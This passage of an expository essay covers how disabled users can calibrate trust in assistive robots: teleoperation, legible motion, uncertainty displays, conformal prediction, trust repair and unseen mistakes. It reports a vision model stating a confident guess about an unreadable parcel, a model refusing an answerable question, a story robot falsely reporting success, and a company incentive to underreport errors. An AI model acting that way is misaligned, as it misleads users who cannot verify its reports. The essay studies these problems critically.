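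If the user had started counting again after the update, the same 20 tasks would have put trust at 0.75, which is much closer to the truth. But users can do this only if they know about the update and can see the results. They would also need to know which tasks the update affected, because a change that improves folding clothes might make the robot worse at handing over a glass. The cause may lie outside the home, since EVE's basic movements, for example, come from training on data from 30 robots.

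### Who is operating the robot?

1X, which makes EVE, has since developed NEO, a smaller humanoid for private homes. In July 2026, Mielnik, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and expected it in American homes at the end of the year, with human operators controlling it at first. Reports from October 2026 differ on whether customers already have it. Mchunu, in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, described it as available for pre-order, while Hale, in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, wrote that it ships to American homes.

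There is less dispute that home robots still need operators. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), reported in late October that NEO was on sale but relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) argues that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

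If users cannot tell whether an operator or the robot's program is acting, they cannot learn what the program can do. Suppose operators succeed at 95% of tasks and the program at 60%. While operators do 80 of every 100 tasks, the user sees 88 successes. If the company later gives the program 80 of every 100, the user will see only 67, even though neither has become worse. A user who knew which tasks the program had done could have predicted the drop.

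Advertising may add to the confusion. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reviewed ten videos from humanoid makers to see whether the makers stated that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had a clear statement, a fourth had a partial one, and five had none. The reviewers could not check the remaining video, from 1X. Without a label, buyers have to guess what the robot can do before they have used it, though a missing label does not mean that a person was steering.

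When a robot has a remote operator, the user also has to trust that person, who could betray them by looking at something private or passing it on. Seven of Sørensen and colleagues' nine participants were not worried about privacy, perhaps because they were used to having carers and visitors in their homes. One participant compared the robot to his alarm company, which could in theory connect to his cameras at any time. He was willing to trust the company but wanted the law to punish abuse.

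The other two did not want anyone looking into their homes without telling them. They suggested making this illegal and keeping a log that users could check. Several participants liked the idea of a light or sound when an operator connected. A blind user could not see the light, though, and some users would need a carer to open the log. Both also depend on the company recording every connection honestly.

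Privacy may matter most to people who rarely have any. One woman in the study, who received help around the clock, said that having people in the house was like being at "work" because she felt she had to be cheerful for them. She thought she could relax more easily with a robot. She could lose much of that benefit if an operator were watching through the robot's cameras, even if the operator never spoke to her.

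## Can a robot tell its user what it will do and how sure it is?

The man in Norway did not know when EVE would let go of his glass, and he needed that information at the right moment. A robot can tell its user what it is about to do, why, how sure it is, and what it cannot do. Each kind of information helps in a different way, and a robot may give one without the others.

| Message | Example from a guide robot | How the user can respond |
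|---|---|---|
| What it will do | "Turning left" | Get ready, or stop it |
| Why | "People are standing ahead" | Wait, or speak to them |
| How sure it is | "This may be a queue" | Check with somebody first |
| What it cannot do | "Glass doors are hard to detect" | Use a cane near them |

The museum robot that Hata and colleagues tested mostly gave reasons for its behavior. When it got stuck beside a slanted wall, it kept announcing that there was a wall. The wall was why it had stopped, but its users needed to know that it could not free itself.

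A robot can report only what its software registers. If a guide robot fails to detect a glass door, it will lead its user into the glass without reporting any uncertainty, and its handle will feel as steady as usual. Users therefore have to learn about such limits beforehand from people who have tested the robot.

### Motion that shows the goal

A robot can show where it is going by how it moves. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. They compare the difference to handwriting, which people make clear for other readers but write out of habit in a diary.

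In their model, the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently, for instance by the shortest path. To guess the goal, the observer considers how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each possible goal. The probability of a goal shrinks exponentially as the detour grows:

probability of a goal ∝ e^(−detour)

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand 20 centimetres apart, and its hand starts 51 centimetres from each. The table shows the results of a simplified version of the model after the hand has moved 10 centimetres. Detours are in centimetres, and both cups are assumed to be equally likely targets at the start.

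| | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0 | 0.9 | 72% |
| Path that first bends right | 1.2 | 4.0 | 94% |

A bend in the hand's path that adds little more than a centimetre makes the robot's goal much clearer. But someone who already knew the goal might wonder why the hand was not going straight there.

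Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person. People who had to guess the goal did better with the legible movements, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure that combined speed and correctness. But the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The two-armed robot's direct reach was also no more predictable than its bent one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected this robot to reach, each described a different path.

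In a second experiment, exaggerating the bend in the robot's path helped only up to a point. In a follow-up, people who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than people who saw a moderate bend, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked with a real robot. Such benefits depend on people watching the robot, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes how legible motion affects people who meet a robot in a hallway. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a robot with an obvious goal can still startle people by jittering or abruptly changing its plan.

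Whether users need predictable or legible motion depends on whether they already know the robot's goal. Someone using a feeding robot knows that the fork is going to their mouth, so exaggerated motion gives them no new information and may alarm them. Odd routes alarmed the man who said he would have "kill-switched" the arm. Legible motion is more useful to a person in bed watching a household robot reach for one of two medicine boxes, because they can tell sooner which box it is reaching for and have more time to object.

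### Signals before the robot moves

Robots can also use signals that are separate from the movement itself. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites a review of ways to communicate a robot's intended motion, such as exaggerated paths, gaze, lights, displays and augmented reality. These are all visual, so none would help a blind user.

In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six disabled people imagined their ideal restaurant robot. They wanted it to give a light or sound signal before it moved, so that it would not surprise them. They preferred lights, beeps, vibrations and brief messages on a screen to long spoken messages. None of them tried a working robot, and they may find a beep more irritating than they imagined when it repeats throughout a meal.

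A signal also has to come early enough for the user to act on it. Suppose a fork takes three seconds to reach the mouth and the user needs four seconds to press a switch with their head. If the robot beeps when the fork starts moving, the user can't press the switch in time, but beeping two seconds earlier would leave them a second to spare.

The table lists suggested channels for different users. The suggestions for deaf people and people with cognitive disabilities are inferences from what these users can perceive or follow, and trials could prove them wrong.

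| User | Channels likely to suit | Likely difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Short speech, distinct sounds, vibration or movement in a handle | Speech can drown out traffic, and an unfamiliar vibration means nothing |
| Deaf | Lights, text, vibration, visible movement | The user may be looking elsewhere, or may read a sign language user's second language slowly |
| Motor-impaired | Any channel the user can perceive, with extra warning time | The user may be unable to turn towards a light or reply during a bite |
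| Cognitively disabled | One short message at a time, always with the same signal for the same action | Percentages, long explanations and lists of options may confuse |

A person who is deaf and blind may be able to use only touch signals, and would need to practise with them before relying on them in traffic.

### Where the reasons come from

A language model wrote the museum robot's reasons for stopping, so they did not come directly from the software that planned its route. When the robot stopped, its detection system classified the cause as a person, an object in front or an unknown obstacle. The language model then received a camera image and instructions listing possible reasons for the stop, and wrote a sentence to fit. Such a sentence can describe the image correctly and still give the wrong reason. For example, if the robot stopped for a low step while a visitor stood nearby, the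 model could plausibly but wrongly name the visitor as the cause.

Participants found the robot's descriptions useful. Over the three weeks, they agreed more strongly that the descriptions helped them understand their surroundings, but their ratings of how appropriate the explanations were did not reliably rise. Some wanted to hear more than others, with one woman requesting seven, five and six descriptions in the three sessions and one man requesting two in the first and none afterwards.

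Some participants wanted to ask the robot follow-up questions. A user who doubted a message could then ask, for example, whether the people ahead were moving. But the answer would come from the robot, like its other descriptions, so it would not be an independent check.

### Showing doubt on a screen or in a movement

Knowing why a robot is acting does not tell the user how likely it is to be right. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) tested two ways for a robot to show how confident it is. They had 36 people work with a robot arm at a mock packing station and told them that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. The arm picked up a box of suspect pills, showed how confident it was that the pills were sound, and put the box in a package. The participant added a box of safe pills and decided whether to ship the package or send it for more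 testing.

For half of the participants, a phone on the arm showed the robot's confidence as a grid of 100 pill boxes, some bright and the rest dark. For the other half, the arm hesitated, hovering over the box for up to six seconds and then taking five to ten seconds to carry it to the package. At 19% confidence, it waited 4.9 seconds and travelled for nine, while at 95% it waited 0.3 seconds and travelled for just over five.

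Each person packed ten packages with a robot that was mostly unsure (15% to 25% confident), ten with one that was mostly sure (90% to 99%) and ten with one that was always 100% confident.

| | Grid on the phone | Hesitating arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of packages shipped out of ten | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| People who shipped all ten at 100% confidence | 7 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| People who changed their mind at 100% confidence | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

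Participants used the information, shipping an average of 1.9 packages out of ten when the robot was mostly unsure, 7.2 when it was mostly sure and 8.4 when it was always certain. Most people with the grid would not ship below a limit they set themselves, often 90% or 95%, but people with the hesitating arm tended to judge the robot as simply confident or not.

Neither the type of display nor the level of confidence significantly affected how much people said they trusted the robot. Measuring only trust would have missed a large difference in what people did.

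Several people with the grid became uneasy when the robot always reported 100% confidence. One said it "seemed too confident", and another thought something had gone wrong with it. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as the correct decision in this condition, but these doubts were reasonable because few sensors are always right.

The experiment cannot show which display would improve calibration, because participants never learned whether the pills were sound. Their estimates of the robot's average confidence are also hard to interpret, because the question was about its average "uncertainty". People with the grid gave an average estimate of 76%. The robot's average confidence was 100%, so the literal answer to the question was zero.

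Before the main experiment, the researchers showed 60 people online videos of six possible displays. People who watched the hesitating arm almost always recognised low confidence, but correctly identified high and full confidence only about half the time. Hesitation therefore seems to show reliably that a robot is unsure, but not how sure it is.

A blind user could not see the grid but might feel through the handle that a robot is hesitating. But a robot can hesitate for reasons other than doubt. Some of the museum robot's users thought its pauses and small movements meant it was looking for a way around, and a feeding arm may slow down near the face purely for safety. A short sound used only for doubt would probably be less ambiguous.

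### When should a robot ask for help?

If a robot reports its confidence as a percentage, the user has to decide what to do about it, which is hard work at every step. The robot could instead act when it is sure enough and ask when it is not. Deciding how sure is enough is difficult, because a language model can give a high probability to a wrong answer.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the limit by a statistical method called conformal prediction, which uses the model's record on earlier cases. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

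1. People collect example situations and mark the correct action in each.
2. For each situation, a language model lists up to four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The system scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model thought the correct action unlikely.
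4. The error rate that the user will accept determines which of these scores becomes the threshold.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 99 example cases and the user accepts errors in 10% of new ones. The method multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold. If that score is 0.8, the method keeps every option with a probability of 0.2 or more.

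Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and 0.15 to a glass one. The plastic and metal bowls remain candidates, so the robot asks which of them the person means. If the probabilities had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would have remained and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

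The method works if the new case comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100, from lowest to highest, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. When it is no higher, the correct action is among the options the robot keeps.

This reasoning holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is worse, the robot asks more often. The table shows results for tasks in an office kitchen, where Ren and colleagues wanted the robot to choose a correct plan at least 85% of the time.

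| | Correct plan | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, never asking | 62% | 0% |
| PaLM 2 with KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 with KnowNo | 87% | 86% |

These language models are from 2023, and a current model would probably need to ask less. But a robot can choose a correct plan and still fail to carry it out, which is why the real robot, using PaLM 2 and KnowNo, completed only 76% of the tasks.

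Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options remain. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, then judge how well each action fits. This reduced how often the robot asked, and made the model less overconfident in situations the robot could not handle. Other work has extended the method to new tasks. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies it to translating instructions into formal logic, and *ENCP* (2026) applies it to robots that follow directions in ordinary language using what they see.

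Asking fewer questions would matter a great deal to people who find answering tiring. In a test of KnowNo with an accepted error rate of 25%, a robot arm sorting toy food asked at least one question in 92% of trials. A person who answers with a mouth joystick might prefer a robot that makes a few more harmless mistakes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee holds on average across situations like those in the examples. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests concern dishes and 10 concern medicines. If the robot is right about 94% of the dishes and 54% of the medicines, it is right 90% of the time overall and meets its target. A separate threshold for medicines would make the user much safer, but setting it would require a separate set of medicine cases.

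The average also covers different possible sets of examples, so with only 99 cases, the true success rate in a particular home could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which made them 99% sure of reaching the target. Labelling 400 cases took between one and a half and four hours, and someone would have to label new cases if the robot moved to a very different kitchen.

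The guarantee also fails if the user cannot answer the robot's questions. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it. Suppose the robot keeps the right option on its list in 90 of 100 tasks, and that it acts alone in 30 of those and asks in the other 60. A user who can answer every question gets 90 correct results. A user who has to guess between two options each time gets about 60: the 30 where the robot acts alone and about half of the 60 where it asks.

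Blind users can easily answer a robot's questions about what they want, but not its questions about what it has seen. If the robot asks whether to heat the soup in the plastic bowl or the metal one, its owner can choose without seeing either. But if it asks whether the label on a box reads 5 or 50 milligrams, the owner is relying on the robot to read it.

KnowNo deals mainly with the first kind. Its guarantee assumes that the language model has a correct description of the objects in front of the robot. If the camera software mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, the robot can be sure of its choice, ask nothing and put metal in the microwave. Ren and colleagues hope to include perception errors in later versions. If the user cannot see, the robot would then also need someone else to ask, such as a carer or a sighted helper on the phone.

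### Confident descriptions of things nobody could read

AI descriptions of pictures can leave out uncertainty that a user needs to know about. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025). Of these, 87% used AI for visual help or would consider it. Many said they struggled to verify its output.

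The researchers then tested 12 models, partly on pictures and videos that blind and low-vision people had taken. Some questions could not be answered from the recording. Asked what a parcel said, one model answered "Amazon", though the video did not show enough to tell. Because many parcels come from Amazon, the guess was sensible and therefore hard for a blind person to catch.

Models can also refuse when they should answer. For example, a model read a book's title correctly when asked in English, but when asked the same question in Greek, it replied that the question could not be answered. If a model often refuses without good reason, its users will learn to ignore its refusals. The 12 models were openly available and fairly cheap to run, so these results may not apply to the best current models.

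*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes researcher Anders Søgaard as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". He wants models to signal uncertainty early enough for the user to take another photo or choose a different solution.

By contrast, the museum robot's designers ruled out phrases such as "I do not know" in its obstacle messages. This choice has some merit, because people who are walking need short messages, and participants liked how concise the descriptions were.

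But the ban also kept the software's uncertainty out of the robot's messages. One of the robot's three detection categories was "unknown obstacle", and the language model had to describe these obstacles as briefly and firmly as any other. A message such as "unclear obstacle ahead" would have been just as short, and it would have given the user a reason to reach out with a cane before asking anyone to move.

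Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed when it could not answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

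The newer model guessed less often and was no less accurate. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 51% will answer about 20 of the other 40 wrongly, and one with a rate of 92% will answer about 37 wrongly.

The test covers factual questions but not the interpretation of pictures, so a model that admits it does not know the date of a battle may still name a parcel's sender from a picture too blurred to read. Anyone choosing a model for a guide robot would need to test it on pictures from the robot's own camera, including some that are too dark or badly framed to interpret.

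Telling a model to express doubt is unlikely to be enough, because a "perhaps" in every message would soon lose its meaning. Conformal prediction could help the robot decide when to mention doubt. Sighted people could label pictures from earlier walks as showing a queue or a crowd, and the robot could mention both possibilities only when both remained in its prediction set. "Three people ahead, maybe a queue" takes no longer to hear than a wrong answer stated with confidence, and a blind visitor can find out by asking the last person in line.

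## What happens to trust after a robot makes a mistake?

Even a robot that accurately reports its uncertainty will make mistakes. How much a mistake reduces trust depends on what went wrong, how much harm it did, when it happened, whether it seemed intentional and whether the user noticed it.

### Fumbles and wrong objects

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative. The table shows how the average score changed after the first video, which ended with the robot's failure for some people and continued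 until the robot succeeded for others.

| What the robot did first | Video ended there | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.4 | +0.2 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.2 | +1.9 |

Trust seems to have fallen more when the robot was clumsy than when it chose the wrong object, although the evidence that the five failures differed was weak after correction for multiple tests. Some people didn't notice that the robot had chosen the wrong object. Of those who saw it put the flask in the bin, 42% thought it had succeeded, though the bottle was still on the table.

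Giving the robot some credit for the stapler is reasonable. One participant still believed in its abilities but doubted that it would pick up the right item, so their trust varied with the function. But if the robot is fetching medicine, bringing the wrong box can do far more harm than dropping one. A blind user would probably hear a box fall but couldn't tell by sound that the robot had delivered the wrong one.

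### How much harm the mistake does

In *Investigating human perceptions of trust and social cues in robots*, Rossi (2020) asked 50 people to rate 20 household mistakes from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Charging a phone in the toaster scored 6.18, telling a visitor the user's secrets 6.12, and bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol 5.28. Fetching the wrong puzzle piece and putting a drink on the far side of the table both scored 2.56. Someone who cannot reach across a table might rate the drink mistake much higher.

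In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues put some of these mistakes into an online story about living with a robot called Jace. For one group, Jace did all ten tasks correctly. The other four groups saw Jace make three mistakes, do four tasks correctly, and then make three more mistakes. One of these groups saw only severe mistakes, one saw only trivial ones, one saw severe mistakes first and trivial ones later, and one saw the reverse. A fire then broke out in the kitchen, and the 154 people in the analysis chose who should deal with it.

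People who had seen no mistakes were more likely to leave the fire to Jace, and people who had seen six severe ones were more likely to tackle it alone. However, one of the supposedly trivial mistakes, putting leftover food in the washing machine, had scored 5.58 in the earlier survey, so not all of them were trivial. People who left the fire to Jace may also have trusted the robot too much, since feeding a dog and playing music are little evidence that it can put out a fire.

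Morales Garza (2018), in *Failure Is an Option*, exposed people to failures in person. Each of 64 participants stood across a table from Baxter while it packed groceries. It handled eight items correctly and failed with three:

- In the threatening failure, it either threw an object at the participant or waved a box close to them.
- In the damaging failure, it either crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole grocery bag off the table.
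- In the third failure, it struggled to pick up a cereal box, and the participant could help.

Participants who saw the whole bag fall gave lower trust ratings than those who saw the crisps crushed (4.9 against 5.9 out of 10). Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two threatening failures, throwing and waving. The study had no unthreatened group for comparison, so it can't show whether threats reduce trust. In the videos, 53 of the 64 participants moved away from the robot during the threatening failure. Morales Garza recruited only people who could stand for half an hour and move their arms freely. Someone in bed could not have stepped back, and might have judged the same movement more harshly.

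### Early, late and repeated mistakes

Researchers disagree about when a mistake damages trust most, partly because they ask about trust at different times. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues point out that asking only after a session hides changes in trust during it, and that the first and last events can distort the answers. They studied trust during the session instead. According to Morales Garza, they found that early drops in reliability affected trust differently from middle or late ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues found that drops in reliability also affected when and how often people switched the robot's level of autonomy.

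Rossi and colleagues tested the timing of a robot's mistakes over three weeks in the Robot House. Six people each visited twice a week and spent time with a robot that served drinks and suggested games. The robot made severe mistakes on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. It revealed personal information to a visitor, and an experimenter rushed in to say that it had left the gas on. At the end, the robot announced a fire in the garage.

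All three people who had seen the robot make mistakes late wanted it to deal with the fire, alone or with their help, while none of the three who had seen early mistakes did, although the robot had behaved well since. With so few people, a split this complete would happen by chance about one time in ten. The online story adds little evidence about the timing of mistakes, because neither of the groups that saw severe and trivial mistakes in opposite orders stood out.

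Morales Garza's results partly suggest the opposite. Participants tended to rate robots as more dangerous when the threatening failure came last. Both findings could be right, since a recent scare may dominate people's feelings at that moment, while a bad first day may change how they interpret everything afterwards. Seeing other failures first also made people less helpful. When the cereal box came first, 26 of 32 people put it in Baxter's gripper, compared with 19 of 32 when it came after the other failures.

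Trust also depends on whether a robot keeps making the same mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed three times, by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place, or failing to grip one. Trust fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it made three different kinds. This may be because people who notice a repeated failure can learn to expect it and work around it, as the dairy operators did with a constant fault.

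### Did the robot mean to do it?

People may respond differently to a robot that seems hostile than to one that seems incompetent. Half of Morales Garza's participants saw a face on Baxter's screen that turned red and angry during the threatening failure. Of these 32 people, 11 said the expressions made them think the robot was angry or had intentions. One said, "Hopefully next time the robot doesn't hold a grudge against me."

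Across the whole study, 31 people said the failures were not accidents and 17 said they were. Some of the 31 may have correctly guessed that the researchers had staged the failures. Violette and colleagues also report that some people attributed the marker pen in the mug to disobedience. According to them, *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that types of failure in a risk-detection task differed only in how they affected the robot's perceived benevolence. A single trust score could miss such a difference.

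### Apologies, excuses and promises

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for attempts to win back trust after a mistake. The table gives invented examples for a household robot that has put the wrong pill in a dispenser.

| Response | Example | What it tells the user about the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I am sorry about this morning's pill" | Almost nothing |
| Denial | "The pharmacy mislabelled the box" | If true, that the robot's own sorting may be sound |
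| Explanation | "I misread the label in dim light" | That the mistake may recur in dim light |
| Promise | "I will get it right tonight" | Nothing, unless something has changed |
| Compensation | The maker refunds a month's rent | Nothing |

Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude from earlier research that apologies, explanations and promises work best for repairing trust. In studies they cite, specific explanations worked better than vague acknowledgements, and a promise increased trust more than an explanation did. But in another study they cite, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had given no response. None of the repair experiments described here tested compensation. Compensation can make up for a broken phone, but it comes from the company and gives no evidence about the robot.

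In one experiment, people who worked on a puzzle with a robot rated it higher when it acknowledged its failures than when it carried on without mentioning them. The robot also apologised when it acknowledged a failure, and after some failures it corrected the mistake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of admitting a failure from the effects of apologising and fixing it. One version of the robot said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. A blind partner would have to feel every piece to find a problem that a sighted partner could see.

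Timing also affects trust repair. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, analysed the choices of 319 people in the simulated office, where a robot led them to a meeting room before a fire alarm sounded. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had gone straight to the room, and 24% did if it had taken a roundabout route.

Some of the robots that took the long way round also displayed a message. An apology or promise straight after the detour made no significant difference, but one displayed during the emergency led significantly more people to follow the robot. The researchers suggest that a promise about "this time" is more concrete than one about a next time that may never come. The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the effects of early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded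 people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply only to those who had paid attention to it.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, again found that delayed trust repair worked better. They also found that attention strongly influenced whether people followed the robot. These results may not carry over to real emergencies. In the smoke-filled corridor, people followed the robot even after watching it get lost, so there was no visible loss of trust to repair.

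Trust becomes harder to repair when a robot keeps making mistakes. Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. The researchers tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and none of these fully restored trust after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan. The researchers call for better repair strategies, but people usually should trust a robot less after three mistakes, so a strategy that completely restored their trust would be a problem unless someone had also fixed the robot.

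### An explanation can be wrong

A robot can also lose trust by doing something unexpected that may not be a mistake. In a study by Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. The robot led them over a bridge in training, but turned off the planned route without warning in the real mission. It told half of the participants that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, but they could not see the river at that point.

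Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. After the turn, ratings fell when there was no explanation but held steady when there was one, leaving them 1.2 points higher with an explanation. That gap shrank to 0.8 by the end of the mission. Half of the participants then learned that the riverbed was dry and they had arrived early, while the other half learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. The first group's final ratings were 1.6 points higher. An explanation did not soften the effect of the bad outcome.

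The robot's explanation misled participants whose mission failed, because the riverbed was not dry enough to cross, but it protected their trust until they learned the outcome. Like these participants before they reached the river, blind users of a guide robot often cannot check its explanation, and they may never find out whether it was true. Similarly, more people followed Robinette and colleagues' robot when it claimed, "This exit is closer," although the marked exit was about as close.

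### Trust can return before reliability does

Success can also restore trust without an apology. In Violette and colleagues' study, everyone saw two more successful videos after the first one, and by then 95% of people were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Betting on it was sensible, since even a robot that fails one time in five is a much better bet than a coin toss. But that failure rate would be far too high for sorting medicine, and two successes do little to rule it out, because such a robot will succeed twice in a row 64% of the time. The run would have to reach 14 successes before such a robot had less than a one in 20 chance of achieving it.

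*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. Trust can also recover while a robot keeps making mistakes, as it did with one that washed people's legs.

An apology that raises trust without any repair to the robot can create overtrust. Suppose a robot sorts pills correctly 80% of the time and its user expects 80%. If a mistake lowers the user's expectation to 60%, a well-timed apology that brings it back to 80% makes it accurate again. But if the user had expected 95%, the mistake might have corrected that expectation, and an apology that restored it would do harm. Esterwood advises that a robot should master the task before it tries to repair trust. Designers who follow this advice would judge an attempt to repair trust by whether it brings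 users' expectations closer to the robot's success rate.

A useful message after a mistake would tell the user what went wrong, whether anyone has fixed the cause, and what to do differently next time. For example, the pill-sorting robot could say, "I may have put the wrong pill in this morning's compartment. I misread labels in dim light, and this is not fixed. Ask someone to check tonight's dose." This may restore less trust than a promise, but it helps the user avoid the next mistake. If an engineer has fixed the fault, the robot should say how many test doses it has sorted since then and how many it got right.

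### When the user never saw the mistake

All of this advice applies only if somebody has detected the mistake. In Rossi's online story, the robot that put the phone in the toaster told its owner it had done the job correctly. The participants could see the toaster, but a blind owner would have had only the robot's report until they went to pick up the phone. Tabatabaei and colleagues note that a robot can detect some failures only partly or not at all. It can't apologise for a failure it hasn't detected, and the user may learn of it from a visitor or from the harm it causes.

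Learning about mistakes late is harder for users than seeing each one as it happens, because they have to revise what they believed about past successes. Suppose a user thinks a robot has sorted 20 doses correctly, then learns that today's was wrong. The robot's record now seems to be 19 out of 20, but if the same fault affected four earlier doses, it is actually 15 out of 20. A message that mentions only the latest mistake would leave the user thinking the robot is much more reliable than it is, so the message should also include when the fault began and which earlier doses it may have affected.

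If the user learns of mistakes only from the robot, an honest robot may seem worse than one that stays silent. If two robots each made five mistakes and only one reported them, the user would think the other was perfect. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports a related effect, in which operators who were less aware of the situation trusted their robot more. A company that tried only to maximise its customers' trust ratings would therefore have a reason to make its robots report fewer mistakes.

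None of the experiments in this section set out to recruit blind people or others who could not observe the robot's mistakes, and Morales Garza required participants to have normal or corrected sight and hearing. The closest evidence comes from people who temporarily lacked information. Kox and colleagues' participants could not see the river, and Rossi and colleagues' participants heard about the gas from an experimenter. Both groups learned during the session what had happened. The experiments therefore do not show how people respond when a robot tells them about a mistake from last week that they cannot confirm.

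When users cannot check a robot's actions, the robot should report a mistake immediately, whatever this does to their trust. Someone who has the wrong pill in front of them needs to know before they swallow it. Robinette and colleagues advise a robot to wait and address its mistake when the user next has to decide whether to trust it. That may be good advice after a mistake that everyone noticed, such as a detour. After a pill error, the robot should also repeat the warning before the next dose, when the user can decide whether to ask someone else to check it.

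## What can justify trust when users cannot check for themselves?

When a robot reports its own mistakes, its user still has to rely on the robot's account. People rely on lifts in a similar way. Hardly any passengers could tell a sound cable from a worn one, but a trained engineer installed the lift, an inspector tests it regularly, and an injured passenger can sue. These arrangements make lifts safer whether or not passengers think about them, so it is usually reasonable to trust a lift without knowing how it works.

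Assistive robots have only part of this support. Trained engineers build them, and makers are liable for defective products. A 2024 EU directive on product liability counts software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules should help people who could not see what a robot did, but only after it has hurt them.

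Household robots are harder to inspect regularly than lifts. A lift does the same few things every year, and inspectors know how lifts fail. A household robot may attempt hundreds of tasks and change with each update, and an inspector is unlikely to retest it in its owner's home. Users therefore depend heavily on proofs, trials and safety rules that apply before the sale.

### What a proof covers

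Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system always has a certain property. Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings in a mathematical model, state the property precisely, and use software to check every situation that the model allows. For example, they might want to prove that a robot never moves faster than 0.2 metres a second when a person is within one metre.

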